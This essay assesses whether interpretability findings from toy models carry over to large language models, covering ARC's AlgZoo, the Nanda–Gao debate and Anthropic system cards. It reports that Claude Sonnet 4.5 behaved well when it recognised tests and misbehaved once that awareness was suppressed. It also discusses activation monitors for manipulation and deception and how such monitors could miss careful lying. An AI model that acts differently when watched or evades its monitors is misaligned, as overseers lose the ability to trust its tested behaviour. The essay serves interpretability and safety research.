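Experiments that take little compute can still misdirect research if they address questions that matter only in toy models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes toy models from the settings it recommends by default. It argues that because they are so artificial, researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It doesn't reject toy models altogether, but says work on them needs a more convincing link to a safety goal. It also lists superposition, for both storing and computing features, as a topic that has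 stayed relevant for years and across different types of network. Much of what researchers know about superposition comes from toy models.

### When a method fails on an easy case

A common argument for testing methods on toy models is that failure there is more informative than success. A method that can't explain a small network with a known task probably won't explain a language model, but a method that succeeds may still fail on a language model because the model is more complicated.

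Failing an easy toy-model test can be stronger evidence about a method than passing it, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 20% chance of working on large models. Methods that work on large models pass the toy test 95% of the time, and methods that don't still pass 70% of the time. Passing then raises the researcher's estimate only to about 25%, while failing lowers it to 4%. With a harder test that only 20% of the methods that don't work on large models could pass, and the same 95% pass rate for those that do, passing would raise the estimate to 54%. Researchers therefore have reason to build toy models with the properties that make language models difficult, such as rare features or many more features than dimensions.

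*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing methods that aim to understand a network completely. Some of the networks read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC asks that an explanation let someone deduce a network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as they could estimate it by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

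The smallest network in this group has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its choice depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the input space. A perfect network would change its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. In the regions that contain this line, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer very slightly to one side of it. Inputs between the two lines get the wrong answer. They make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating such a small error rate by running the network would take tens of thousands of examples.

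This approach divides the possible inputs into regions and checks each one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list the network reads. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and they think they more or less understand it. They did not reach that level of understanding for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others have denser connections. They could not use this partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy well enough.

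The Alignment Research Center considers understanding such networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do these tasks. This is a serious failure on an easy case for anyone who wants complete understanding.

Failure on a toy model doesn't always count heavily against a method, because the method may work better on larger networks. Methods that rely on averages over many neurons, for example, could fail on a network with 16 neurons and still succeed on one with thousands. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing ways to predict the average activations of networks with random weights. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on this problem, reports that these methods beat running the network on sample inputs when the network is very wide, but break down as it gets deeper.

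A toy model may also lack structure that an interpretability method relies on. For example, words in real text occur together in regular ways, and a method that uses these correlations to find features would fail on artificial features that occur independently. That failure would be little evidence of how well the method works on language.

The toy test may require a fuller explanation than the safety task does. ARC asks for a nearly complete explanation, but researchers can change a model's behaviour in useful ways with much less. Failure to explain the 432-parameter network is therefore strong evidence against claims of complete understanding, but only weak evidence that a monitor for one kind of behaviour would fail.

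### Practical tasks or complete understanding

Nanda helped produce the best-known explanation of a toy model, the one for modular addition, but has since become sceptical of complete understanding. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda saying the idea "hasn't really panned out". In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would judge its work by measurable tasks on current models, chosen to stand in for a larger safety goal, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks.

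Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

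The essay also draws on the team's work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. For months, the researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations with few active features, and they learned little about whether the method was useful. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

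Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, while a deeper understanding is more likely to apply to future models that differ from current ones. Gao sees small models as a first step, because fully understanding a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2.

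As evidence of progress, Gao compares an early description of the circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary" with recent work at OpenAI. The early circuit included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they come from models trained to be easy to interpret, and it is not yet clear whether the same is possible for ordinary models. Gao also acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

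One reader objected that complete understanding is impossible even for a single question about a model, because a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change the answer. Attempts to verify that a feature is absent face the same problem. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal itself, because they doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

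Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is pursuing an approach that might avoid this objection. Computers would search for the explanations and use them to predict a model's behaviour, so the explanations would not have to be short enough for a person to understand. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. But Christiano also thinks it more likely than not that finding such explanations is much harder than training the network, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

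Judging research by practical tasks has its own risks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but have to compete with them on the same measures, so researchers will keep whatever scores well, even if it contributes nothing to understanding. Nanda's team also recognizes that a practical task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could do very well in tests but miss more careful deception.

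For safety decisions about current models, Nanda's team has the stronger case, because a result such as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be useful without complete understanding. Gao's argument supports continuing to study small networks, but it doesn't justify treating an explanation of a small network as an explanation of a large model.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model and the tests it has undergone. One section covers "white-box" analyses, which examine a model's internals as well as its answers. These included large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results.

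*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers gave its features labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", then estimated which features affected the model's behaviour. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so, and checked whether suppressing these signs changed its behaviour. In June, the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card again combined interpretability with behavioural tests, including when it discussed reckless or destructive actions by the related model Mythos 5.

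These methods draw partly on toy models, since sparse autoencoders grew out of the toy model of superposition. But if suppressing a direction changes Claude's behaviour, that is evidence about Claude even if the toy model was wrong about how features overlap. The label on the direction could still be wrong, and suppressing the direction could have side effects, as it did in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

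The toy model's assumptions matter more when researchers find nothing. An inactive feature for strategic manipulation shows that the model isn't manipulating anyone only if the autoencoder has captured every way the model represents manipulation. That assumption is a narrower version of the doubtful premise behind enumerative safety.

Evidence about whether toy findings transfer also comes mostly from models much smaller than those developers now release. Most of the tests on number codes, two-fact circuits and memorized text used open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 200 times as many. Exceptions include work on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but analyzing large models in detail takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of replacement model used to trace circuits can take thousands of hours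 of processor time, even for a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers outside the companies also can't inspect the weights of closed models. Researchers therefore still mostly don't know which mechanisms from toy models are present in the largest models.
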